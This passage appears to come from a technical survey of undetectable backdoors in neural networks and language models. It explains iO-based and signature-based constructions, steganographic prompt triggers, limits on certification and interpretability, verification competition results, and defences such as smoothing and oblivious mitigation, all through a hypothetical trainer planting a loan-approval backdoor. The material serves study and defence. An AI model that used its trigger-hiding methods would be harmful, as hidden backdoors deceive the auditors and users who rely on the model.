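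The Diffie–Hellman assumption looks the least safe, because a large quantum computer would break it and the December 2026 announcements left its status unclear. Lattice-based constructions avoid it but use newer assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) relies on LWE and two recent variants, one of which it introduces. Attacks already exist against some forms of the other variant, evasive LWE, though *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) proposes ways to prevent them.

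Obfuscated programs are still enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* records that early constructions turned a formula of size *s* into an obfuscated program of size about *s*^10.92, which later work reduced to *s*^5. Even at *s*^5, a formula of size 1,000 becomes a program of size 10^15, ignoring constants. Many later schemes start from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one function of an encrypted input and learn nothing else about it. Turning this into indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) normally means running the encryption procedure inside itself, once for every input bit.

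Diamond iO replaces that repeated encryption with matrix multiplications. In the June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2^118 times faster, and that the step now takes less than 10^−31% of the time needed to run the obfuscated program once. If the conversion took a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than two million times the age of the universe. They conclude that iO "remains far from practical".

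Suegami's team, Machina iO, has also written software for part of the construction. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, although a 16-row table would describe the same function. The 2025 software hid only a stored key, not the whole circuit as full iO would, and Suegami warned that its security settings might be too optimistic. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the team's parent programme at the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026 and listed the project as 10% complete. By comparison, each small clothing picture in Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment takes 6,272 bits at the usual 8 bits per pixel.

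### From query access to the weights

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, set aside the overhead of iO and asked what Snoogle could do if iO were available. They assume that even an honest trainer obfuscates. In what they call the honest obfuscated pipeline, the trainer uses any method to train a network, converts it to a circuit that reads each input number to a fixed number of binary digits, applies iO to the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

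Their theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient iO exist. It applies to any trained network whose output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes. A cheating trainer can then follow the same pipeline but add a backdoor just before the obfuscation step, with these results:

- No efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest obfuscated one, even with every weight.
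- A trigger changes each input number by at most ε and brings the output within ε of a value the trainer chose in advance. The trainer can make ε as small as desired.
- The backdoor is non-replicable.

Obfuscating the signature backdoor would not be enough to prove this. Valid signatures exist even though nobody without the key can find them, so the honest and backdoored circuits give different answers on some inputs. iO's guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input.

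Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. The backdoored circuit stores the string and gives the trainer's chosen answer only if the input contains both a seed that produces the string and a valid signature. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer.

The proof uses a hypothetical intermediate circuit, identical to the backdoored one except that its stored string is truly random. There are 2^256 possible strings and at most 2^128 of them have a seed, so a random string has one with probability at most 2^−128. Otherwise, no input can pass the check, so the intermediate circuit computes exactly the same function as the honest one. iO then makes the obfuscated versions of these two circuits indistinguishable.

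The intermediate and backdoored circuits are also indistinguishable after obfuscation. If an auditor could tell them apart, anyone with a 256-bit string of unknown origin could test whether it came from the generator by building the circuit around it, obfuscating the circuit and running the auditor on the result. No efficient test can do this. The auditor's advantage in distinguishing the honest circuit from the backdoored one is at most the sum of its advantages in distinguishing each from the intermediate circuit, and both are negligible.

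The generator alone would give a replicable backdoor, because every trigger contains the same seed. Adding a signature prevents this, because each signature is valid only for the input it signs.

The written proof does not mention that honest trainers must pad their circuits with idle gates to match the size of a backdoored one, because iO protects only circuits of equal size. If the bank specified a pipeline with no room for padding, the extra size of Snoogle's circuit might reveal the backdoor.

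### Triggers in text

An image can carry the trigger in the least significant digits of its pixel values, but text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that can hide a string of bits in a prompt and later recover it. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when the hidden bits contain the right seed. Under the same assumptions about iO and one-way functions, the tampered model is indistinguishable from an honest obfuscated one.

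This version is weaker in two ways. It omits the signature, so anyone who recovers the seed from one trigger can use it in other prompts. It also assumes a steganographic function without constructing one. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, for example, using a typo for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelt, which a human reader would surely notice, though a less conspicuous code might exist.

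### Refusing an obfuscated model

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the obfuscation theorem requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which makes those models less natural than the networks in their own theorem. If the bank can recognise the obfuscation, it can refuse any model that has it without having to find the backdoor.

The converted network should be easy to recognise, because it consists largely of simulated logic gates and repeats the same circuit many times, a structure that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The repetition is needed because a ReLU network cannot jump from one binary digit to the next. The conversion therefore runs the circuit on 2*n* + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with *n* numbers and takes the median answer. For a picture with 784 pixels, that means 1,569 copies of the circuit.

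This also explains how the theorem fits with a 2022 remark by Goldwasser and colleagues that iO alone does not give white-box undetectability. If honest trainers deliver ordinary networks and Snoogle delivers an obfuscated one, the obfuscation distinguishes Snoogle's network from the others. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this by having honest trainers obfuscate their networks too, but they think it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure.

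They argue that honest companies would have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their designs and private training data while letting customers run the models themselves. This argument partly relies on the virtual black box, since it describes customers who learn nothing beyond what queries would show, which iO does not guarantee. Obfuscating a useful network with iO currently takes more computation than any company can manage, so the bank loses nothing by refusing such models today.

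If iO came to need little computation, a flat refusal to accept obfuscated models could exclude honest suppliers. The bank could instead ask a supplier to show a trusted auditor the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The auditor could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the delivered model, and then inspect the original. Snoogle would have to reveal its added check or fail the comparison.

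### Interpretability as an audit method

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers by studying its weights and internal activity. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient method can do this well enough to expose a backdoor in every network. Suppose a method reported backdoors in tampered models from the obfuscated pipeline noticeably more often than in honest ones. Its reports would then distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. (iO also underlies a proof that general circuits cannot be defended at run time.)

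Without obfuscation, an auditor could read the generator, the stored string and the check, but could not efficiently tell whether the string has a seed, and therefore whether any input can activate the backdoor. Finding such a mechanism would still be reason enough to reject the model, as with the plain signature check, but obfuscation hides the mechanism.

These results concern networks deliberately built to resist explanation. They do not establish that ordinary trained networks are equally hard to explain, and whether training can produce obfuscated structure unintentionally is a separate question. An interpretability method could fail on every obfuscated circuit and still explain most of the models that banks buy. An auditor could then reject any model the method fails to explain, provided enough honestly built models pass. The auditor would also need a way to tell whether an explanation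 is complete, since one that accounts for the model's answers on 99.9% of applications could still leave out the backdoor.

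## What undetectability implies for certificates

If the bank cannot detect a backdoor in Snoogle's classifier, it might still seek a certificate of some property that no backdoored model has. The obvious candidate is robustness, which means that no small change to an application reverses the decision. A certifier is an efficient procedure that examines a model and either certifies a property or declines. Undetectability limits certifiers too, because one that accepted many honest models and few backdoored ones would be a detector. This is true even though certification looks easier than detection, since a certifier may decline in any doubtful case.

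Let *s* be the largest probability with which the certifier accepts a model that lacks the property. Let ν be the largest advantage that any permitted test has in telling honest models from backdoored ones. Every backdoored model lacks the property, so the certifier accepts one with probability at most *s*. The certifier is also one of the permitted tests, so its acceptance rates for honest and backdoored models differ by at most ν. Therefore

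Pr[the certifier accepts an honest model] ≤ *s* + ν.

Suppose the bank insists on *s* = 1% and ν is negligible, as in the 2022 theorems. The certifier then accepts at most about 1% of honest models. An auditor could match that by accepting 1% of models at random without examining them. Tolerating more errors does not help, because a certifier that accepts 90% of honest models must also accept about 90% of backdoored ones.

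For the 2026 construction with 1,000 inputs and 10 rows, ν is roughly 10%. At ν = 10%, a certifier that accepts 1% of backdoored models (*s* = 1%) can accept at most 11% of honest ones. To accept 90% of honest models, it would have to accept at least 80% of backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing time.

The real ceiling in that case is lower still. Bogdanov and colleagues also bound the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance that is stricter about unlikely events. Let *R* be the ratio E[*N*²]/E[*N*]² from their proof, where *N* counts the possible keys. If a certifier accepts honest models with probability *q* and backdoored ones with probability *p*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

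(*q* − *p*)² ≤ (*R* − 1) × *q*(1 − *q*).

A ratio of 1.02 corresponds to ν = 10%. With *p* at most 1%, *q* can then be at most about 3.7%.

### When the bound applies

The first premise concerns computing time. If a backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable, ν covers only polynomial-time tests, so the bound does not apply to a slower certifier. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, the bound applies however long the certifier runs.

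The bound also requires every backdoored model to lack the certified property. Backdoored models are about as accurate as honest ones, so the bound does not rule out certifying accuracy. Whether it applies to a robustness certificate depends on the distance the certificate covers. If Snoogle's triggers change the requested amount by up to 100, every backdoored model fails a certificate that covers changes of 100. A certificate that covers changes of only 5 may be true of a backdoored model, so the bank could obtain one and still have no protection. If a fraction η of backdoored models have the certified property, the bound rises to *s* + η + ν.

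Finally, the certifier must see the same kind of information in both cases. For the Fourier networks, this can include the weights, the training data and the trainer's record of its random numbers. If Snoogle must also answer questions or supply a proof, the theorems no longer give the size of ν, because a cheating trainer may be unable to produce what an honest one can. An auditor who sees *k* independent models from the same trainer may have an advantage of up to *k*ν, so at ν = 10% the bound places no limit on the advantage of an auditor who sees ten models.

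### The bound in reverse, and the 2022 roadblock

By the same inequality, if a certifier accepts 90% of the models that a training method produces, and at most 1% of models that lack the property, then it distinguishes honest models from backdoored ones that lack the property with an advantage of at least 0.89. The training method therefore has no undetectable backdoor that violates the certified property, including backdoors that nobody has invented yet.

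Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. They imagine an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, there are classifiers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the robust ones, even though every input to them has an adversarial example. The researchers add that the same reasoning applies to any future robust training algorithm.

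The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that an ideal algorithm has an undetectable backdoor. Such an algorithm might not have one, and a good certifier for its classifiers would prove that it has none.

The signature theorem gives a backdoor that auditors limited to queries cannot detect, for every training procedure whose inputs can hold a signature, so no efficient certifier limited to queries can accept more than a fraction of about *s* of the classifiers, even if they are perfectly robust. The obfuscation theorem gives a similar result for auditors who see every weight, provided that honest trainers obfuscate their models, which would take more computation than anyone has.

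The Fourier networks are a much weaker example. The honest networks are not robust at the key's distance either, because Christ and Gunn's attack works on them too. The formula makes this plausible. A change of length 1 in any direction typically shifts each neuron by about one full cycle, enough to scramble the neurons' outputs, and the key in the earlier example had length 20. A trainer can fit the last layer robustly, as Goldwasser and colleagues allow, but this protects only against small changes in the neurons' outputs. A certifier is therefore right to decline an honest Fourier network, and the theorem does not rule out any certificate that would have been correct.

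The 2022 paper therefore shows an obstacle to certificates that rely only on queries to the network. It does not give an example of a robust network that no efficient procedure can certify even when the weights are available.

### A difference that the weights do not contain

In the 2026 construction, honest models contain collisions too, so a certificate that none exist would be false for honest and backdoored models alike. A certificate that outsiders cannot efficiently find collisions would not distinguish them either, because it would be true of both if lattice problems are hard.

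The bank wants to know whether Snoogle knows a collision. Two trainers could deliver identical files even if one drew the first layer at random and the other chose it to fit a key, so the bank cannot tell them apart from the file alone. The inequality still applies if "bad" means "made by a trainer who kept a key", so a certifier that sees only the weights can accept at most a fraction *s* + ν of honest models.

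Goldwasser and colleagues mention an earlier example of this problem in cryptography, Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to allow a backdoor. The standard contained two constants, and anyone who knew a secret number relating them could predict the generator's output. Such a number exists for any valid pair of constants, so users could not rule out a backdoor by studying the constants and needed to know how they were chosen.

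### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

In 2017, before the backdoor theorems, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce an output in a forbidden range. The problem is in NP because a "yes" has a short proof. Once someone specifies which neurons are on and off, the network becomes linear and a standard algorithm can find the input. The problem is as hard as anything in NP because a small network can encode a logical formula.

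*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test problems built this way. Each variable of a 3SAT formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1, so a neuron that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) can act as a penalty for breaking it. Two more neurons per variable can add the penalty max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all the penalties zero. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, this takes 700 hidden neurons. If a verifier could decide in polynomial time, for every formula, whether such an input exists, then P would equal NP.

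NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so an efficient verifier could still succeed on almost every model a bank will buy. The networks on which it fails may be ones that nobody would ever train. Undetectability concerns the models that a particular training method usually produces, so it can rule out nearly all certificates for that method.

Snoogle chooses its own weights and could deliberately produce a network that is hard to verify. Relusplitter, the program that generated one set of the competition's problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A sound verifier would run out of time on such a network, and the bank would refuse the model. Worst-case hardness can therefore keep Snoogle's model from being certified, but that is of little use to Snoogle when honest competitors can get certificates.

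Most successful verifiers calculate the range of values each neuron can take and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too loose. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and we want to prove that their sum never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding the ranges proves only a limit of 2. If we treat positive and negative *x* separately, one neuron is zero in each case and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. A network with 300 such neurons could in principle need 2^300 cases. In practice, many neurons stay on or off throughout the input range and need no split.

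In the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The field is also growing. The competition had 8 teams and 16 main-track benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026.

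The 94% applies to problem sets that the competing teams chose by vote. The designers of some sets had left out problems that were too easy or had obvious counterexamples. The networks range from about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The table lists some of them, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded region |
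| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets set conditions over a range of flight situations |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | The class is the same throughout a box of sentence codes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | No change of 1/255 per pixel alters the label of a given image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | No small change to chosen pixels alters the label of a given image |

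Guarantees over a whole input space appear only for networks with a handful of input variables. For images, each guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. These guarantees barely extend to language models. In the sentence filter, the proof covers a two-layer network whose input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. A backdoor in that language model would be outside the proof.

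### What certified networks rule out

Some training methods are designed to produce networks that a verifier can certify, and the reverse argument can be applied to their results. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained this way. The best one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN proves that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel would alter it. α,β-CROWN left another 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

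Suppose Snoogle had a version of this network in which a key holder could change the label of any image with a perturbation of that size. A sound verifier could not certify any image for that version. With the honest network, the chance that ten random images would all fail certification is 0.34^10, or about one in 50,000. Checking ten images takes less than three hours. If other runs of the same training method give similar networks, this method has no undetectable backdoor of that kind.

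Snoogle might still plant a backdoor that works only on the third of images that the verifier cannot certify, or one that needs larger changes than the certificate covers. Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its accuracy. When trained for changes of 8/255, a network of the same design labels only 57.2% of images correctly, and the verifier certifies 35.5%.

The bank could also run the verifier on each image as it arrives. The original image is a near neighbour of the trigger but has a different label, so the trigger fails certification, but so would about a third of ordinary images.

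All of this assumes that the verifier is sound, and the competition results give some reason for caution about that. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT gave 94, and five of the 13 tools gave none. None of the problems was designed to fool a particular verifier. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the arithmetic can change the result in borderline cases, so a cheating trainer could aim for those cases.

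One competitor, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after searching for violations and finding none. Its author describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Another set of test problems contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard search methods, which exposes verifiers that treat a failed search as proof. Against Snoogle, a failed search would provide no more evidence than the query tests discussed earlier.

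### Proofs about ordinary software

Formal verification of ordinary programs has recently gone much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that, in a mathematical model of the computer, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

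*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, describes the method. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of inputs and check for failures. The project converted those tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of the permitted size could cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which the proof checker Rocq can verify mechanically. Rocq rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust Claude.

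Size is only part of the reason that networks lag behind. "The program never crashes" has a precise meaning for any program, but it is of little interest for a neural network because multiplying and adding numbers rarely crashes anything. Even in ordinary software, proving it would not rule out a backdoor, since a login program that never crashes can still contain a secret master password.

A complete specification does exclude backdoors. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. If the standard fixes the right output for an input, any trigger that produced a different output would contradict the proof, however well hidden it was. The bank would need a similar definition of the right loan decision for every applicant, and if it had one, it would hardly have needed to train a network. People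 use neural networks mostly where nobody can write the specification, so AI systems that are better at finding proofs will not remove this obstacle by themselves.

### Ways around the bound

Since the bound depends on its premises, an auditor can get useful certificates by changing one of them, for example by restricting the architecture. Suppose the bank accepts only networks in which each layer stretches distances by a limited factor and the product of these factors is at most 10. The bank can compute these limits from the weights. An input change of length 0.01 then moves the network's score by at most 0.1, so it cannot reverse a decision whose score is more than 0.1 from the threshold. Such a network cannot contain a hidden signature check, because the check has to switch the answer abruptly. Some earlier studies cited by Bogdanov and colleagues found that such limits also improved quality.

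However, the restriction only helps if it addresses the specific threat. The 2026 backdoor exists in networks whose later layers obey limits on both stretching and shrinking, and its security proof relies on those limits. They prevent a small change from having a large effect, but still allow a large change to have almost no effect.

The bank can also settle for a weaker property, such as robustness around particular images. This helps only if backdoored models lack that property. Two tools in the competition offer probabilistic guarantees, which scale to larger networks but can hold for a model that misbehaves on a negligible fraction of inputs. Randomised smoothing certifies an averaged version of the model instead of the model Snoogle delivered.

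The remaining option is to give the auditor information that the weights lack. A robust network may have a proof of robustness that the trainer knows but an outsider could not find in reasonable time, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output checkable proofs of this sort. For the 2026 type of network, the bank could also draw the random first layer itself, have Snoogle train the rest, and check that the first layer is unchanged and that the later layers respect the limits. Any tight collision in the finished model would then give a collision in the bank's random matrix. If lattice problems are hard, Snoogle could not efficiently find one either.

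## Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

The bank does not have to know whether Snoogle's classifier contains a backdoor if it can stop any backdoor from working. The undetectability theorems do not rule this out, because the bank can apply the same procedure to every model without distinguishing honest models from tampered ones. It could change the weights, change how it queries the model, or check each application as it arrives.

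### Training the model further

The simplest defence is to run more gradient descent on the delivered network, using the bank's past applications, and hope that the small changes to the weights break the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail completely. Snoogle can convert any network into one that gives the same answers as the original on every input and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, for any number of steps and any loss function. The conversion is fast, adds one layer and increases the network's size by only a constant factor.

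The method relies on redundancy. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Suppose the network consists of three copies of a classifier and a final neuron that takes a majority vote. A small change to a weight in one copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to a weight in the final neuron does not alter the result of the vote. No small change to a single weight therefore affects the loss, so every component of the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural ways of building the signature check already have this property.

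The theorem still leaves some defences to a bank that can see the weights. Ordinary networks change a little under further training, so the bank could treat a network that never changes as suspicious and refuse it. The voting argument also covers only changes to one weight at a time and losses that depend only on the network's answers. It does not cover replacing a whole layer or adding noise to all the weights at once, though either would risk making the network less accurate.

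### Averaging over noise

The bank can also leave the model alone and alter the inputs. If the bank had rounded every requested amount to the nearest hundred, it would have disabled the 20,013.47 trigger without knowing it existed. But if Snoogle expects rounding, it can put the trigger elsewhere. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about tax returns, where the trigger is whether the address reads "East 64th Street" or "E 64th St."

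Randomised smoothing is a more general version of this idea. The bank makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise of width σ to every coordinate of each copy, queries the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. The MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), *Backdoors in ML*, give the main theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The smoothed model gives the same answer to every input within distance

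*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most *t*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

A flat boundary shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the model approves everything on one side of a plane and refuses everything on the other. If an input lies at distance *t* from the plane, a noisy copy stays on the input's side with probability *p* = Φ(*t*/σ). If *p* is 0.9, then *t* is 0.64, and no shorter change can take the input across. The theorem guarantees that no other shape of boundary gives a smaller radius for the same *p*. In practice the bank has to estimate *p*. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, it can be 95% confident only that *p* is at least about 0.884, which reduces the radius to 0.60.

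This guarantee holds for every model, including one in which an adversary has planted an undetectable backdoor. It does not cover accuracy, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a smoothed model stays accurate if the correct answers themselves vary smoothly. The bank can check the smoothed model's accuracy on its held-back applications.

Choosing σ is difficult. In the earlier example of a Fourier network with 10,000 inputs, the key had length 20. To get a radius of 20 at *p* = 0.9, the bank would need a σ of about 15.6. If ordinary inputs have coordinates of size about 1, that much noise would obscure them. More noise also tends to push *p* towards one half, which shrinks the radius, and with enough noise the smoothed model gives every applicant the same answer. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design triggers that change the input by more than *R*. The 2022 paper notes that error-correcting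 codes would let the signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger.

Snoogle can also defeat smoothing by corrupting a whole neighbourhood. Suppose an application has 100 numerical fields and the bank uses σ = 0.5, so the noise has a total length of about 5. Snoogle picks an applicant it wants to favour and makes the model approve everything within distance 6 of that person's application. About 99.7% of the noisy copies fall within that distance, so the smoothed model approves the loan, and the formula certifies the approval out to a distance of about 1.4. The certificate is correct because the answer really is stable, even though the answer is wrong. The bank's accuracy test would not reveal the problem if hardly any ordinary applications fall in the corrupted neighbourhood. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that an outsider can corrupt an honest trainer's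 model in the same way by poisoning the training data.

### Querying at random points

The neighbourhood attack works because smoothing queries the model only near an input that Snoogle chose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at points that are each random over the whole input space. Snoogle cannot have corrupted the model's answers at many of these points without spoiling its accuracy. The method requires random self-reducibility, which means that one can compute the answer on any input from the answers on random inputs. Computer scientists studied this property in the 1980s as a way to get correct answers from faulty programs. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares such a defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

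Alam and Saalmann explain the method for polynomials. Suppose the correct answers are given by a degree-2 polynomial in any number of variables, with all arithmetic modulo a prime. Snoogle's model is wrong on at most 1/9 of the inputs, and Snoogle chooses which ones. To find the answer at *x*\*, the bank draws a random direction *b* and queries the model at *x*\* + *b*, *x*\* + 2*b* and *x*\* + 3*b*.

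Because *b* is uniformly random, each of these points is uniformly random when taken by itself, so the model is wrong there with probability at most 1/9. The probability that it is wrong on at least one of the three is at most 3/9. All three answers are therefore right with probability at least 2/3. Along the line, the polynomial reduces to a quadratic *q*(*t*) in a single variable, and three values determine a quadratic. The bank can then compute the answer at *x*\* as

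*q*(0) = 3*q*(1) − 3*q*(2) + *q*(3).

For example, let the correct answer be *x*₁² + 3*x*₁*x*₂ + 5 modulo 17, and let *x*\* be (2, 3). With *b* = (4, 1), the bank queries (6, 4), (10, 5) and (14, 6), where the correct answers are 11, 0 and 11. The formula gives 33 − 0 + 11 = 44, which is 10 modulo 17. This is the correct answer at (2, 3), since 4 + 18 + 5 = 27 is also 10 modulo 17. The bank never queried the model at (2, 3), so it doesn't matter what Snoogle made the model answer there.

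One line may give the wrong answer a third of the time, so the bank repeats the procedure with fresh directions and takes the most common result. With 301 lines, the probability of a wrong final answer is below one in ten million. Corrupting a ball around *x*\* no longer helps Snoogle, because random lines leave the ball immediately. For degree *d*, the method uses *d* + 1 points per line and tolerates an error rate of 1/(3(*d* + 1)). It can take far fewer queries than learning the whole polynomial. A quadratic in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, but each line takes only three queries.

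### What secure mitigation guarantees

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* turns this idea into a general definition. A mitigator is an efficient procedure that can query the suspect model and draw labelled examples from a source the defender trusts. The defender also fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which depends on the data but not on the suspect model. It could be, for instance, the distribution of models that the bank would get by training honestly. The mitigator is secure if two things hold for every suspect model with error at most ε₀:

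- The distribution of the mitigator's output is essentially the canonical one. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between them is negligible.
- The output has error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The bank therefore ends up with practically the same result whatever model Snoogle delivers. The definition does not depend on triggers or keys, so it also covers backdoors that nobody has invented yet, and even a plain list of favoured customers. All the mitigators in the paper need only black-box access, so they work just as well against backdoors that cannot be detected even by reading every weight.

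A global mitigator returns an entire clean model, while a local mitigator takes one input and returns the answer a clean model would give. Local mitigation can use far fewer resources, but the bank has to run it on every application. Either kind must use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard Snoogle's model and train its own.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate and the true labels to have a suitable structure. The bank can test the model's accuracy, so the structure of the labels is the only security assumption. This assumption is reasonable even with an adversary, because Snoogle chooses the model but not which customers repay their loans. The bank could still be wrong about the structure, in which case the guarantee fails.

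### Structure in the true labels

Real data rarely come as remainders modulo a prime. If inputs are real-valued and confined to a bounded region, a point such as *x*\* + 3*b* may lie outside it. The query points must also remain uniform over the region. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions with *x*\* at the centre. If the bank picked a point uniformly along a random radius, half of its queries would fall in the inner ball of half the radius. That inner ball has only 2^−100 of the volume, so Snoogle could corrupt all of it without a visible loss of accuracy. For uniform queries, the distance *r* from the centre must instead have probability density proportional to *r*^99, which puts nearly every query close to the surface. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give an efficient way to draw such points for any bounded convex region, with all of them on one line through *x*\*.

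For linear labels, the bank draws two points this way, fits a straight line through the model's two answers and extends it back to *x*\*. It repeats this and takes the median. Extending the line magnifies small errors. In the 100-dimensional ball, both points typically lie within a few hundredths of the surface and about a hundredth apart, but the bank has to extend the line over a distance of about 1, so an error of 0.001 in one answer can become an error of about 0.1. The theorem guarantees a final answer within 1 of the truth only if the model's error is within 0.0005 on most inputs.

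Snoogle can also steer the answer within the permitted margin. A refined version of the mitigator uses trusted examples to measure any systematic bias and subtract it. This removes Snoogle's influence on average, provided that the noise in the true labels is not malicious, but Snoogle can still affect how much the answers vary.

The theorem on global mitigation concerns functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of "yes" values in some set of inputs is odd or even. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the suspect model is close enough to the true function that no weight differs by more than 0.1. Then every parity with a nonzero weight in the true function has a weight of at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight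 of at most 0.1 in size. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can efficiently find all the parities with weights above 0.15 in size by querying the model. It finds the same list whether or not the model has a backdoor. The bank then re-estimates the weights from trusted examples, so nothing that Snoogle chose remains in the final model.

In the table, *s* is a security parameter. The probability of failure becomes negligible as *s* grows.

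| True labels close to | Output | Queries to the model | Trusted examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of *n* real inputs | One answer | Order of *s* | None | Errors grow by a factor of order *n* |
| A linear function with benign noise | One answer, right on average | Not dependent on finding the backdoor | Some | Errors grow by a factor of about *n*^(9/10) |
| A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* real inputs | One answer | Order of *ds* | None | Errors grow by a factor of order (*nd*²)^*d*, up to a constant inside the bracket |
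| A τ-heavy function of *n* yes-or-no inputs | A whole model | Polynomial in *n*, 1/τ and *s* | Some | The suspect model's squared error must be at most (τ/6)² |

These limitations are severe. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the polynomial factor is 160,000 before constants. Some such growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem, where the defender has to recover the polynomial exactly. The heavy functions include all decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 inputs, with τ = 1/512. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem then applies only to a model that errs on at most one input in about 38 million, and checking that by random tests would take more than 100 million labelled examples. Even so, mitigation would take far fewer steps than the standard learning algorithm, which here takes on the order of 1,024^10, or about 10^30.

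All the theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over their region, and some assumption about the distribution is necessary. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that a learner that must work for every distribution gains almost nothing from querying the target function, because it can draw a moderately large labelled sample and treat it as the full set of possible inputs. It then knows every label in that set and can answer its own queries. If Snoogle is honest and delivers a perfect model, a mitigator that worked for every distribution would be learning from queries to the true function, so it could not be much faster than learning from examples.

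Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove another lower bound, for labels with no structure. If each label were an independent coin toss, a query would reveal the label of one input and nothing about any other. A mitigator that used *k* examples and *q* queries could do no better than store the labels it had seen in a table, and a learner could fill an equally large table with about 2(*k* + *q*) random examples. Both bounds concern black-box mitigators, and reading the weights might help in some cases.

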